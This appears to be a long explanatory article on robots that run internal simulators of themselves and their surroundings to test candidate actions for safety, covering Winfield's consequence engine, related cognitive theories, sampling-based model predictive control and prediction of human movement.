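# Robots that simulate their actions before taking them: internal simulators for safe and ethical action selection

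## What it means for a robot to carry a simulator of itself

A robot with a simulation-based internal model runs a simulator while it works. The simulator represents the robot's own body and control program, the surroundings its sensors currently detect, and the people or machines moving nearby. The robot simulates each possible action before acting and rejects those that have bad outcomes for itself or someone else. The idea began in the 1940s as a hypothesis about brains, and roboticists built working versions decades later. Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the University of the West of England in Bristol, described the best-documented version, the "consequence engine", in *Robots with Internal Models* (2014).

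Suppose a delivery robot is driving down a hospital corridor and a person is walking towards it. It can go left, go right or stop. According to Blum, Winfield and Hafner (2018) in *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots*, conventional mobile robots drive very slowly, flash lights or sound an alarm, and halt when a proximity sensor detects an obstacle. If the person still fails to notice the robot, the two are likely to collide, so safety depends mostly on the person's intelligence. A robot with a simulator can instead test each action before taking it. It sets the simulator to the current positions of itself and the person, simulates going left for a few seconds while the person walks on, and records whether they collide. Then it resets the simulator and repeats the run for going right and for stopping.

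Winfield gives a simpler example with illustrative figures. A robot is approaching a wall on its left and a deep hole straight ahead, and it has four possible actions. In simulation, if it moves ahead to the left, it hits the wall after 5 cm. If it moves straight ahead, it falls into the hole after 10 cm, which the simulator records as a collision with the bottom. It hits nothing if it moves 20 cm ahead to the right or stands still. Because the safety test rates these last two actions as equally safe, the robot's ordinary program chooses between them, and it goes right because that way leads towards its destination.

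### The working vocabulary

The robot's ordinary program, its controller, turns sensor readings and a goal into motor commands. A forward model predicts the result of a command. Given the current situation and the command "turn left", it estimates what the sensors will register next. An inverse model starts from the desired result and finds a command that produces it. Control theorists often use "inverse model" and "controller" interchangeably.

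Schenck, Hasenbein and Möller (2016), in *Detecting Affordances by Visuomotor Simulation*, used both forward and inverse models in a wheeled robot that had to tell corridors from dead ends. The robot had three commands: move forward about 10 cm, turn left about 15 degrees, or turn right about 15 degrees. One forward model predicted how each obstacle's position and size in the camera image would change after a command, and another predicted whether the robot would bump into something. While the robot stood still, an inverse model generated the next command from the predicted scene, the forward models predicted the result, and the cycle repeated. If any simulated path got through the obstacles, the robot classed them as a corridor.

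A simulator combines many such predictions by moving the robot, the walls and the other agents forward together in small time steps, so that they can interact. Blum and colleagues note that most forward models predict only a short step ahead, whereas internal simulation covers more of the surroundings and reaches further into the future. They see no clear border between the two, because short steps can be chained.

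A rollout is one simulated run of one candidate action, and its horizon is the length of future it covers, in seconds. Blum and colleagues tested their robot in a miniature corridor 2.2 m long, where five other wandering robots stood in for inattentive people. They estimated that the robot needed a horizon of roughly 10 seconds, enough to travel a metre at its top speed of 0.1 m per second, to have a chance of avoiding the others.

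No rollout exactly matches what the real robot and its surroundings do, and the difference is called the reality gap. Schenck and colleagues' robot had a small, typical gap, turning 13.7 degrees when commanded to turn 15. A simulator that modeled each turn as the full 15 degrees would be off by more than 15 degrees after a dozen turns in the same direction, enough to send the simulated robot through a doorway that the real one would miss. Schenck and colleagues avoided this by fitting their forward model to recorded movements instead of to the commands.

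Inaccurate starting data also widen the gap between prediction and reality. Blum and colleagues let six robots drive around an arena for 489 seconds and compared their real paths with the paths the simulator had predicted from each moment. The typical error, relative to the distance travelled, grew steadily as the predictions reached further ahead. The researchers attributed much less of this error to the simulator than to the motion-capture cameras that supplied the robots' positions, which accounted for most of it because their coordinate system was misaligned by about 3 degrees.

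A robot's internal simulator can run on a separate computer. In *On internal models, consequence engines and Popperian creatures* (2014), a post on the website Robohub, Winfield explains that the first consequence engine ran on a laptop, which exchanged data with a small robot over Wi-Fi. He calls the simulator "logically" inside the robot. It belongs to the robot because its results feed into the robot's next decision.

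### From a hypothesis about brains to a design for robots

In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik divided the way thought predicts events into three steps. A person translates an outside process into symbols, reasons from those symbols to others, and translates the result back, for instance by building a bridge to the finished design. Craik observed that machines already did this. Kelvin's tide predictor, made of pulleys and levers, looks nothing like a tide, but it combines oscillations in the same way and so predicts the height of the water. For Craik, a model is any physical system whose parts are related in the same way as those of the process it imitates, in the respects that matter at the time. A model is useful because it is cheaper, faster or more convenient than the real thing.

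Craik then proposed that a brain might hold a "small-scale model" of the outside world "and of its own possible actions", and could use it to try out alternatives and pick the best. The second phrase matters most for robots, because a model for choosing actions has to include the one who acts, whereas a tide predictor leaves out its owner. Craik's three steps also fit the corridor robot closely. Sensing sets up the simulator, rollouts serve as the reasoning, and a motor command carries the result back into the world. Craik also described what is now called the reality gap, before anyone had a robot to measure it on. He wrote that every working model is an analogy, and that because it differs from its original it must break down somewhere.

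John Holland, an American computer scientist, extended the idea from brains to any system that adapts. In a 1992 essay, which Winfield quotes, he wrote that an internal model lets a system look ahead to the consequences of its actions "without actually committing itself to those actions". *Adaptive Computation* (2016), a review of his legacy, lists internal models and prediction among the central themes of his theory of adaptive systems. Winfield took the name "consequence engine" from this line of thought. It refers to a mechanism that estimates what actions lead to and is separate from the mechanism that carries them out.

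The philosopher Daniel Dennett explained why such a mechanism is worth having. In *The Role of Language in Intelligence* (1994), he arranged creatures in a "Tower of Generate-and-Test" by how they find out which behaviour works. Darwinian creatures, at the bottom, have fixed designs, which natural selection tests by killing off the bad ones. Skinnerian creatures, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, try out actions one by one and repeat what succeeds, which works well as long as an early mistake does not kill them. Popperian creatures reject the worst options internally before acting. Dennett named them after the philosopher Karl Popper, who said that this arrangement "permits our hypotheses to die in our stead". Dennett developed the scheme further in two books, as Godfrey-Smith recounts in *Towers and Trees* (2018). Winfield took it from the first, *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995),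 when he described his robot as an artificial Popperian creature.

Dennett attached a condition that roboticists quote less often. The inner environment must favour, more often than not, the same actions that the real world would reward, and it must be possible to explain without miracles how the necessary information got there. He warned against picturing it as a replica of the world, complete with its physics, in which a little stove in the head would burn a little finger. A robot's simulator is closer to a replica than anything Dennett had in mind for brains, but it meets the condition. Engineers wrote the physics in, sensors supply the current positions, and a simulated fall into a hole does no damage and only adds an entry to a results table. Dennett's test of success is also the right one for robots, because a simulator can get many details wrong and still be useful if it ranks the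 actions correctly.

Germund Hesslow, a neuroscientist at Lund University, described how a brain might do the testing. His theory, published in *Conscious thought as simulation of behaviour and perception* (2002) and revisited in *The current status of the simulation theory of cognition* (2012), rests on three assumptions. The brain can start an action and suppress it before any muscle moves. It can activate its sensory areas internally, much as real perception does. And a suppressed action can trigger the perception that would normally have followed it. That perception can prompt another suppressed action, creating long chains of imagined actions and results. Brain imaging supports the first two assumptions well. Hesslow concedes that there is little direct evidence for the third, on which look-ahead depends, though he finds plenty of indirect evidence.

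Roboticists cite Hesslow as a forerunner, but their machines work differently from the brain he describes. He holds that the brain simulates with the same circuits it uses to move and perceive, whereas a consequence engine is a separate piece of software running beside the controller. He also avoids the term "internal model" because he thinks it tends to suggest more explanatory power than it has.

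Hesslow and two colleagues tried his own version on a simulated robot. In *Internal simulation of perception*, Ziemke, Jirenhed and Hesslow (2005) evolved neural networks that steered the robot along corridors and predicted its next sensor readings, then "blindfolded" it by feeding the predictions back in place of real readings. The first networks predicted the side sensors well enough but usually failed to predict when the front sensors would detect a wall. The front sensors had a range no longer than the robot's own width and so were seldom active. A network could therefore score well on average by predicting no change, even though it missed the rare event that mattered most. In a second series, the researchers gave the robot a longer-range sensor and a simpler world, and selected networks only for successful blind driving. Some robots then drove blind for hundreds of steps, although the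 readings they generated bore little resemblance to the real ones. Such predictions are enough for steering but would be a poor basis for a safety check, because an engineer could not compare them with the world to see whether they were right.

Rodney Brooks, who led the behaviour-based school of robotics, held that "the world is its own best model", so a robot should respond directly to what it senses rather than consult an internal description that may be out of date. For simple tasks, the evidence partly supports him. Blum and colleagues cite experiments by Johansson and Balkenius in which a purely reactive robot could outperform one that anticipated, although anticipation helped in complex navigation when the predictions were good. However, unless its designer planned for holes, a reactive robot can only find out that a hole is deep by driving into it.

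### The first robots to do it

Richard Vaughan and Mauricio Zuluaga of Simon Fraser University in Canada addressed this problem in *Use Your Illusion* (2006). Their mobile robot had no description of many of its own internal processes, so it could not work out in advance which positions and movements were possible for it and search among them, as conventional planners do. Instead, it rehearsed the task in a simulation of itself. The method suits tasks with a high risk of what they call robot "death", since a simulated failure gives the same warning as a real one without damaging the robot. They showed a minimal system working both in simulation and on a real robot. Their work showed later designers that a robot can predict its own behaviour without any theory of it. Blum and colleagues' simulated robots, for example, ran exactly the same control code as the real ones.

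Winfield calls Vaughan and Zuluaga's work "perhaps the first" experimental demonstration of a robot using a model of itself to foresee and avoid unsafe actions. Blum, Winfield and Hafner later described their own paper as the first, to their knowledge, to propose simulation-based internal models for safety, which is hard to reconcile with that earlier credit. Robots had internal simulators for other purposes before either paper. *A Cognitive Robot Architecture Based on 3D Simulator of Robot and Environment* (Chella and Macaluso, 2007) lists several, including MURPHY, a robot arm that planned its movements off-line, and a miniature robot that Owen Holland and Rodney Goodman described in 2003. Chella and Macaluso's own Cicerobot guided visitors round the Archaeological Museum of Agrigento in Sicily. It compared its camera image with the one its simulator predicted, used the difference to correct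 its estimate of its position, and could run a plan in simulation before carrying it out. Vaughan and Zuluaga added the use of rehearsal to avoid destruction.

Hugo Gravato Marques and Owen Holland named this general ability "functional imagination" in *Architectures for functional imagination* (2009). They defined it as the mechanism by which a machine with a body simulates its own actions and their sensory consequences, and gains some behavioural benefit from doing so. The last condition excludes a robot that runs simulations and then ignores them. They also listed five requirements they considered necessary and sufficient. As Schenck and colleagues summarise them, the system must be able to hold motor commands that it does not execute and sensory states that it generates itself, predict future sensory states, have goals, evaluate the predicted states and select an action. Marques and Holland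 tried simple designs of this kind on simulated and real robots, including a humanoid modelled on the structure of the human body.

### Two things it is not

Nearly every robotics laboratory uses simulators, mostly to develop and test control programs before risking them on hardware. A simulation-based internal model runs while the robot is operating. It can use the same software, and Blum and colleagues built theirs on a slightly modified version of Stage, an off-the-shelf simulator. Winfield explains that a simulator used this way has to start from the robot's current surroundings, return to that same state before each candidate action, and pass on the outcome of every run for evaluation.

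Some robots carry a simulator of themselves but don't use it to check their next move. Winfield describes a swarm by O'Dowd and colleagues in which each robot continually used an onboard simulator of itself and its environment to evolve better controllers, replacing its current one about once a minute.

The other source of confusion is the term "internal model", which control engineers used long before Winfield did, usually to mean a set of equations for the machine under control, which they call the plant. A car's cruise control, for example, may rely on a model of how speed responds to the throttle. That model treats a hill only as a disturbance to correct for and leaves out the car in front. Such models work very well for keeping a machine steady, and engineers can prove a good deal about them. Winfield objects only that they leave out the surroundings. Some robots that simulate themselves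 also leave out their surroundings, such as the four-legged machine of Bongard and colleagues, which modelled only its own body. A model of the plant alone can predict where a robot will be in ten seconds, but not that a person will be standing there. The simulator in Blum and colleagues' corridor experiment included the walls and the other five robots, and it predicted how those robots would turn away from the walls and from one another.

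## Building the loop that tries out each action

A consequence engine repeats one short cycle while the robot is running. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) described its parts in *Towards an Ethical Robot* and built a working version for the e-puck, a small two-wheeled research robot. The corridor experiment in *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots* used the same design with different rules.

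### One cycle, step by step

At the start of each cycle, a tracking module finds the position and heading of the robot and every other agent nearby. The engine copies these into the simulator, which already contains a map of the surroundings, and simulates the first candidate action. The simulated robot runs a copy of the real robot's control program, so simulating an action such as "drive to that point" includes whatever the real robot would do on the way, such as swerving when its infrared sensors detect an obstacle. The simulation produces a path for every agent.

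An evaluator then checks the paths for physical events such as collisions or falls, and a separate set of rules turns those events into a score. Once every candidate action has a score, the engine passes the whole list to the part of the controller that selects the next action.

```
repeat while the robot is running:
    situation = locate(robot, other agents)
    for each candidate action a:
        reset the simulator to situation
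        paths    = simulate(a, horizon)
        events   = evaluate(paths)
        score[a] = apply_rules(events, task_value[a])
    send all scores to the robot's action selection
```

Keeping the evaluator separate from the rules lets an engineer redefine a good outcome without changing the simulator. Winfield and his colleagues did this. Under their 2014 rules, the robot could go into danger to protect another robot. In the later corridor experiment, the rules only kept the robot at a safe distance from the others.

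In an invented example, a delivery robot is driving at 0.5 m per second along the middle of a corridor 2.4 m wide. A person looking at a phone is walking towards it at 1 m per second, from 6 m away and 0.3 m to the left of the robot's line. The robot can stay where it is, or it can drive to a point 1.5 m ahead and wait there, either in the middle of the corridor or 0.7 m to either side of it. It simulates each action over a horizon of 8 seconds and counts the action as dangerous if the centres of robot and person come within 0.8 m of each other. Each action has a task value for the progress it makes, and a dangerous action loses 1,000 points.

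| Candidate action | Closest approach | Time | Result | Task value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0.4 m | 4.5 s | dangerous | 8 | −992 |
| Ahead | 0.3 m | 4.5 s | dangerous | 10 | −990 |
| Ahead right | 1.0 m | 4.5 s | safe | 8 | 8 |
| Stay | 0.3 m | 6.0 s | dangerous | 0 | −1,000 |

The robot sets off to the right. Half a second later, the engine discards these results and starts again from the new positions. If the person has crossed to the other side, the results for left and right swap and the robot changes course.

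Staying put fails here because the simulated person never looks up. With a horizon of 5 seconds, it would have passed because the rollout would have ended with the person still a metre away. The scoring also has a weakness. If a second person blocked the right-hand side, all four actions would lose 1,000 points, and the robot would choose "ahead" for its higher task value, even though that action brings it closest to the first person. To address this, an engineer can grade the penalty by the severity of the outcome or give the robot better actions to choose from.

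Each rollout assumes that the robot keeps to one action until the horizon. A real robot can switch actions at every decision, so the possible futures form a branching tree. With four actions and a decision every half second, there are 4¹⁶ different sequences in 8 seconds, more than four billion. Blum and colleagues ignored the branches. They consider this a valid simplification as long as the controllers are stateless, meaning that they react only to the present situation. Statelessness also makes the duplicate easy to start, because there is no half-finished manoeuvre or running timer to copy. However, the engine can't plan a sequence such as "wait two seconds, then pass on the right". It can only produce one by choosing to wait now and to pass at a later decision.

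### A governor beside the controller

The 2014 engine runs in parallel with the robot's ordinary controller and acts as a governor, changing the choice of action when necessary. Without the engine, the robot still works normally but can't test actions in advance. The e-pucks executed ten steps of their current action each second, including infrared obstacle avoidance, while the engine refreshed its scores about twice a second. A slow simulation or a dropped network message would therefore reduce the robot's ability to predict the results of its actions but wouldn't stop it from avoiding obstacles.

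This arrangement lets an engineer add the engine to a controller that already works, and remove it to measure what it contributes. Blum and colleagues ran each set of starting positions twice, once with the engine and once with infrared avoidance alone. But if the engine stops, the robot keeps moving without protection unless somebody has programmed it to halt when the scores stop arriving. The controller also makes the final choice of action, so it could in principle pick one with a poor score.

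In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* (2019), Bremner, Dennis and colleagues instead made commands pass through the check. They divided the controller into three layers. The top layer sets goals, such as fetching a beer from the fridge. The middle layer breaks each goal into tasks, such as moving to the fridge and opening the door, and the bottom layer turns each task into movements. Between the middle and bottom layers, they inserted a separate ethical layer that simulates the proposed tasks, ranks their outcomes by an ethical rule and passes on only the best task. They chose this position because their rules applied most naturally to tasks.

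When the layer is in the path, it checks every task before the robot acts on it. The layer is still a separate component, so engineers can verify it independently of the rest of the controller. But the robot now depends on it for each new task. If the layer stalled, the robot would presumably continue with the last approved task, even if the situation had changed.

### Where the candidate actions come from

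An engine can only choose among the candidate actions it is given. In the 2014 experiment, each candidate was a destination. Winfield and colleagues laid a grid of 6 by 5 points over one square metre of the arena, around a hole and the robot's goal. The engine tested driving to each point, including some inside the hole. They left out the rest of the arena because covering it would have exceeded the simulation budget, the total simulated time the robot can compute between two decisions. For the corridor, Blum and colleagues used a grid of 6 by 3 points measuring 2 m by 0.8 m. These coarse grids still gave fairly smooth paths because the robot could switch to a new destination while it was between two points.

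A fixed grid includes places that the robot's own task would never take it. The 2014 robot needed those places to keep a second e-puck out of a hole. The second e-puck stood in for a person, as a "proxy human", and was heading for the hole without being able to detect it. The first robot could turn it away only by leaving its own route and driving into the second robot's path.

Bremner and colleagues object that the grid worked only because the setting was constrained. Most surroundings don't divide neatly into squares, and the number of candidate actions soon becomes unmanageable. For example, five positions for each joint of a seven-joint arm make 78,125 combinations. They also object to changing the main controller so that it lists every possible behaviour, because the ethical layer is then no longer independent and engineers can't test it by itself.

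The easiest alternative is to simulate only the tasks that the controller already proposes. This keeps the list short and requires no changes to the controller, but the layer can then only veto tasks. If a person is walking towards danger and none of the proposed tasks would stop them, vetoing them all doesn't help.

Bremner and colleagues therefore added a planner module inside the ethical layer. The layer first simulates the actions the controller proposes. If the person ends up too close to danger in all of them, the layer calls the planner, which projects the person's path and marks three points on it. The first is the earliest point the robot can reach in time to intercept the person, and the other two are equally spaced further along. The layer then simulates the robot moving to each point and compares all the candidates. The researchers kept the number of candidates small so that the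 robot would respond quickly.

They tested this with two Nao humanoid robots in a 3 m by 2.5 m arena with one dangerous object and one safe one. One robot acted as a proxy human and walked towards the dangerous object. The other robot's controller proposed walking to either object, but in both simulations the proxy human came too close to the danger, so the planner added its three points as options. The furthest point failed the same test, and the robot chose whichever of the other two kept it further from the danger. The proxy human stopped when the robot came within half a metre, and the robot then continued to the safe object. The simulated walking times were inaccurate, so the robot approached the proxy human from the side instead of head-on, but it updated its plan about once a second and still arrived in time.

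The demonstration shows that the mechanism works under favourable conditions. The proxy human walked at about half the robot's speed and was programmed to stop for obstacles, which a hurried or frightened person might not do. The planner also relies on a rule of thumb for one kind of emergency, in which a person walks straight towards a known hazard. Bremner and colleagues acknowledge that this rule doesn't generalise well and suggest replacing it with Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of earlier trials to decide what to try next.

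### How detailed the simulator has to be

The simplest simulators use ballistic prediction, which assumes that another agent will keep its present direction and speed. Bremner and colleagues added simple obstacle avoidance to this. Their simulated robot and person each headed straight for a goal, steered round known obstacles and stopped within half a metre of each other. This method takes very little computing, and an engineer can check it by hand, as in the corridor example above. Bremner and colleagues argue that a model needs only enough fidelity for the setting where the robot will work, and theirs contained two moving agents and two stationary objects.

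Stage, the simulator in the e-puck experiments, models wheeled robots and their sensors on a flat floor plan, so it captures the turns away from walls and other robots that a straight-line prediction would miss. Blum and colleagues ran it as a server. The engine sent it each robot's starting position and controller settings, along with the length of the rollout, and Stage returned each robot's complete path. An engineer who needs more rollouts can add more servers.

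A more detailed simulator has more settings that can be wrong. Blum and colleagues adjusted the simulated infrared sensors until the simulated robots turned near walls as the real ones did. With those settings, simulated robots occasionally got stuck on a wall during long rollouts, and the researchers found no adjustment that fixed this while keeping the paths accurate. The fault was harmless in the physical experiments because of noise in the real robots' movements. But when the researchers simulated the whole experiment, including the robot that carried the engine, the fault spoiled 10 to 20 per cent of the runs, which they discarded.

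A full physics engine such as MuJoCo models forces, joints and contacts. A robot needs one if it has to predict whether it will topple or whether a box will slide when pushed, because a flat floor plan can't represent either event. The right level of detail therefore depends on the events the evaluator has to detect. For example, positions are enough to check whether the robot stays 0.8 m away from people, but predicting whether it will fall on them requires physics.

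Physics engines were once too slow for this use. Howell, Gileadi and colleagues reported in *Predictive Sampling* (2022) that MuJoCo could simulate a 27-degree-of-freedom humanoid 4,000 times faster than real time on a single processor thread. They used that speed to search for new actions, whereas a consequence engine would check a list of actions.

### Searching instead of filtering

Their method is a form of model predictive control, which uses a model to optimise a short sequence of future commands, carries out the first and then plans again. Engineers invented model predictive control in the late 1960s and have used it in settings such as chemical plants. The sampling-based form optimises with rollouts, so it closely resembles a consequence engine.

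Predictive sampling, the method that gave Howell and colleagues' paper its title, is the simplest version. The robot always has a current plan, a curve of motor commands over time that a few numbers θ describe. The planner makes N − 1 copies of θ, adds random noise to each, and simulates all of them along with the unchanged plan. It gives each rollout a total cost

J = c(x₀, u₀) + c(x₁, u₁) + … + c(x_T, u_T),

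where x is the state of the robot and its surroundings at each time step, u is the command and c is the cost of that moment. The plan with the lowest J becomes the new current plan. The robot carries out the beginning of it while the planner measures the situation again and starts the next round.

Howell and colleagues offered this as a baseline because it is "*not good*", yet it competed surprisingly well with more elaborate methods. They say this is partly because the situation keeps changing, so a robot gains more from measuring again and replanning than from perfecting an outdated plan.

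Two other methods make fuller use of the rollouts. The cross-entropy method refits its sampling distribution to the best few candidates (*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, 2026). Model predictive path integral control, or MPPI, combines all the candidates in a weighted average. A candidate with total cost S gets a weight proportional to exp(−S/λ), so lower-cost candidates count for more, and a small λ gives nearly all the weight to the lowest-cost one. *Do My Samples Help?* (Dierking, Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) treats all three methods as one loop that samples, simulates, scores, updates and selects. The consequence engine runs the same loop without the update, so it uses its results to choose the robot's next action but not to choose which candidates to test in the following round.

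The update lets a robot find actions that nobody listed. Commands can also change during a rollout, so the search can find "wait two seconds, then pass on the right" as a single plan. But this method is harder to check than a short list of actions. The robot carries out the current plan directly, with no ordinary controller to fall back on. Danger is usually just one of several costs, and the robot chooses only the lowest-cost plan that the search happened to find.

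Averaging can also produce a dangerous plan that no rollout has tested. If passing a person on the left and passing on the right are equally good, the average of the two plans goes straight through the person. *Reference-Free Sampling-Based Model Predictive Control* (Schramm, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to guard against this kind of failure on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. The planner uses averages to guide its search, but the robot carries out only the best plan that has been through a complete rollout. With this method, the real robot walked and jumped without any preset gait, using about 30 rollouts per round on an ordinary processor.

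Howell and colleagues had shown their results only in simulation, but the method has since been used on real robots such as the Go2. Some of them test no more candidates than a consequence engine does. In *Locomotion on Constrained Footholds via Layered Architectures and Model Predictive Control* (2025), a Go2 crossed a set of blocks by comparing four sampled options at a time. The robot failed to reach the last platform in 80 per cent of attempts when it used a standard rule of thumb to place its feet, but only once with the sampling method. In *Whole-Body Model-Predictive Control of Legged Robots with MuJoCo* (2025), Zhang, Howell and colleagues instead estimated how small changes to each command would alter the outcome, then adjusted the commands in the direction that improved it. They used this method to control real four-legged robots and a full-sized humanoid.

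*Sumo* (Zhang, Sorokin and colleagues, 2026) describes the system most similar to Winfield's design, built for Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot with an arm. Spot already had a neural network that kept it balanced and turned commands such as "walk forward" into joint movements. The system runs a copy of that network inside every rollout, just as the consequence engine contains a duplicate of the robot's controller. The planner therefore had to search only over high-level commands, and the simulated robot no longer fell over whenever a command was clumsy. In simulations of Spot moving five different objects, this design succeeded in at least 80 per cent of trials with each object, while a search over individual joint commands never exceeded 50 per cent.

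On the real Spot, the planner compared 32 rollouts in each round, each 1.5 seconds long. The robot succeeded in 8 to 10 of 10 attempts at each of eight tasks, including standing a 15 kg tyre upright, though it was too heavy for the arm to lift. It did so by combining its arm, legs and body in ways that an engineer would struggle to list. A robot choosing how to pass someone in a corridor needs such a search much less, because a few manoeuvres cover most of what it could sensibly do. An engineer can read the list of manoeuvres, see why each one failed and notice what is missing.

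### What the robots didn't do for themselves

In the e-puck experiments, the robots relied on a commercial motion-capture system to locate one another. Its cameras tracked reflective markers on top of each robot, and the system sent all the robots' positions over Wi-Fi. The hole in the 2014 arena existed only as coordinates, which the software gave to one robot but not the other. The e-puck's own computer was too weak to run the Stage simulator, so a laptop ran it, along with the consequence engine and the action selection. Bremner and colleagues also used external tracking, with four cameras, for their Nao robots.

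These shortcuts removed much of the difficulty. Motion capture gave the engine almost perfect data at the start of each rollout. The researchers programmed the map in advance, so the 2014 robot couldn't respond to changes in its surroundings. All the robots in the corridor were identical, so a copy of the robot's own controller was also an accurate model of the others'. Blum and colleagues point out that a robot using its own camera would have to find the others with the same processor that runs the simulator, leaving less computing power for simulation.

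Howell and colleagues described the same obstacle in 2022. They called real-time estimation of the robot's situation the most obvious but most difficult route to controlling hardware. Newer experiments have only partly overcome this difficulty. The robot Spot received its own position and those of the objects from motion capture, and a desktop computer with 64 processor cores sent it commands over Wi-Fi. Zhang and colleagues think compact computers are now fast enough to do this work on board, but they left that for later.

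Dierking and colleagues tested whether faster computers can make up for poor starting data. Their robot arm had to push a T-shaped block to follow a moving target, but the arm kept hiding the block from the camera that tracked it. The planner could simulate 9,600 rollouts per round. It did worse when it tested 9,600 commands from its single best estimate of the block's position than when it tested 600 commands, each from 16 possible positions.

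In another task the arm balanced a rolling ball on a plate without a rim. Motion capture located the ball well, but the simulated ball began each rollout with the wrong rolling motion, and the planner reacted too late. The researchers corrected the motion by running the simulation for 12 extra steps before scoring, and the arm then kept the ball on the plate for two minutes. When they dropped those steps and used the saved time to try more candidates and replan twice as often, the arm could no longer track the target reliably.

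## Predicting what people and other robots will do

A rollout can start from perfect measurements and still be wrong, because the simulator also has to predict what people and other robots will do. It can predict the robot's own movements by running a copy of the robot's control program, but it has no such program for a person, so an engineer has to choose a model. The options range from assuming that the person will move in a straight line to using a neural network trained on recordings of crowds.

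### From straight lines to learned models

The simplest model assumes that people stay where they are. The next simplest, ballistic prediction, assumes that they keep moving in a straight line. The corridor experiment combined it with simple obstacle avoidance. Winfield (2018), in *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind*, compares the straight-line assumption to how a pedestrian allows for someone looking at a phone. It suits that case because a distracted person probably won't step aside.

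A straight-line prediction fails when someone is about to turn. If the robot knows where people might be going, it can guess the destination instead. *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2017) describes a Nao robot that was given two possible destinations for a second Nao, its proxy human. The first robot measured the angle between the proxy human's gaze and the direction of each destination, took the destination with the smaller angle as the goal, and simulated a straight walk there. The researchers had programmed the proxy human to look towards its goal, and the goal was always on the list. The method would fail if a person glanced at a clock or headed for a door that wasn't on the list.

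A robot can also consider several predictions at once. Trautman, Ma and colleagues, in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, recorded where customers lingered in a university cafeteria and grouped those places into "hot spots". They estimated how often people went from one hot spot to another and how long each trip took. Their robot predicted several weighted paths for each customer and adjusted the weights as the customer moved.

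A robot can also predict another agent's actions by running a copy of its own controller from that agent's position. This works if the other agent is an identical robot, but people don't run the robot's program. Copying a whole consequence engine also creates a regress, because the copy needs a model of the first robot, which needs a model of the second, and so on. An engineer has to stop the regress at some point, for example by using a ballistic prediction.

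Learned models replace these assumptions with data. The Human Scene Transformer, a neural network trained on recordings of pedestrians, takes the recent positions of everyone in a group and predicts several ways the group might move next. Engineers can include the robot in the group so that the predictions account for its influence on people.

Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance*, compared four of these models in a room 3.5 m square, where two people and a robot kept crossing each other's paths. They ran the study with 40 people in Michigan and 40 in Toulouse. Besides the learned model, they tested CoHAN, a planner that assumes people and robots cooperate to avoid each other. They measured average displacement error, the mean distance between predicted and actual positions, over a horizon of 4.8 seconds:

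error = (1/T) Σ ‖s_t − s*_t‖,

where s_t is the predicted position at time step t, s*_t is the actual position and T is the number of steps.

| Model of the person | Error in Michigan | Error in Toulouse |
|---|---|---|
| Stays still | 1.44 m | 1.25 m |
| Constant velocity | 1.15 m | 0.93 m |
| Human Scene Transformer | 1.20 m | 1.09 m |
| CoHAN | 1.51 m | 0.95 m |

The constant-velocity model, the simplest that assumes any movement, was the most accurate at both sites. The learned model was at a disadvantage because the researchers hadn't adapted it to such a small workspace. But even the lowest errors, about a metre, were large for a room of that size.

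### Rules about others or a copy of oneself

Theory of mind is the ability to predict and explain one's own actions and those of others. Psychologists and philosophers disagree about how people do this. According to "theory theory", people apply innate or learned rules about behaviour, such as "someone who is thirsty will look for a drink". According to "simulation theory", they imagine themselves in the other person's place and use their own decision-making to work out what they would do.

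Winfield matches these accounts to two versions of the consequence engine. In both, the robot predicts its own behaviour by simulating itself. In the first, it predicts the behaviour of others with a simple rule, usually ballistic prediction, so he calls it a hybrid of simulation theory and theory theory. In the second, it models others as copies of itself, which he calls pure simulation theory. He concedes that even the second contains some theory, because engineers wrote the physics of collisions into the simulator.

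The corridor and rescue experiments used the hybrid version. Winfield used the pure version for imitation and for a thought experiment in which robots tell each other stories. He prefers simulation theory because engineers can build it, and says he has no principled reason to think it is the better account of human minds.

### When both robots step aside

In the corridor experiment, only one robot could predict the others. In the pedestrian experiment, two robots with the same consequence engine moved towards each other, and each assumed that the other would go straight on. Winfield reports that in four of five runs they passed smoothly, both turning left or both turning right. In the fifth, one turned left and the other right, which put them on the same side. They then did the "dance" that pedestrians do when they block each other's way, before passing safely.

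In a later account, Robohub's *The pedestrian experiment* (2018), Winfield says that between one in ten and one in five simulated trials produced a dance. The robots started in slightly random directions, which he thinks almost certainly explains why only some trials did.

In a simplified case, two robots approach each other along an east-west corridor, both angled slightly north. Each predicts that the other will continue north, so each turns south to avoid it. Each then predicts that the other will continue south, so both turn north again. The predictions are wrong because each robot is also predicting the other's path and turning to avoid it. If one robot starts angled north and the other south, their predicted paths don't cross and neither has to turn.

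A more accurate model of the other robot wouldn't necessarily help. If each robot simulated the other's consequence engine, including its straight-line prediction, each would foresee the other's turn to the south and so stay north, where they would meet instead. Another layer of prediction would only change which side they met on. As long as both robots reason in the same way, at the same moment and from mirror-image positions, they will make matching choices.

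The robots can pass each other only if they differ in some way. Winfield says one robot usually changes direction first. The other then sees the new direction, and its straight-line prediction becomes correct. Small differences in position or timing could be enough to cause this. In one simulated dance, however, the robots didn't pass until each had turned five times, and when Winfield wrote the post he was still trying to find out what had ended the impasse.

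Designers can supply the difference themselves. If both robots keep right, they can pass without predicting anything, but a robot can't rely on strangers to follow the same rule. The robot in *Look Further* (2026), built for residential buildings, starts making room when a person is still 8 m away, so the person has time to respond. Making a robot slower to switch actions is less promising. Vanderelst and Winfield's Nao switched only if the best action scored at least 0.2 more than the next best, which stopped it from reacting to noise. But in a dance, each turn avoids a predicted collision, so the difference in score would probably be large enough to trigger a switch.

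People can also prolong an impasse on purpose. When a cafeteria customer stood in front of Trautman and colleagues' robot, it stopped and rotated to find a clear path. The customer worked out what the robot was doing and kept moving around to stay in front of it.

### Working out a goal by simulating it

A robot can also use a copy of itself to work out why another agent moved as it did. *Rational imitation for robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2017) bases its method on experiments with infants. Fourteen-month-olds who see an adult switch on a lamp with her head often imitate the head movement. They do so less often if her hands were occupied, apparently because they assume she used her head only because she couldn't use her hands.

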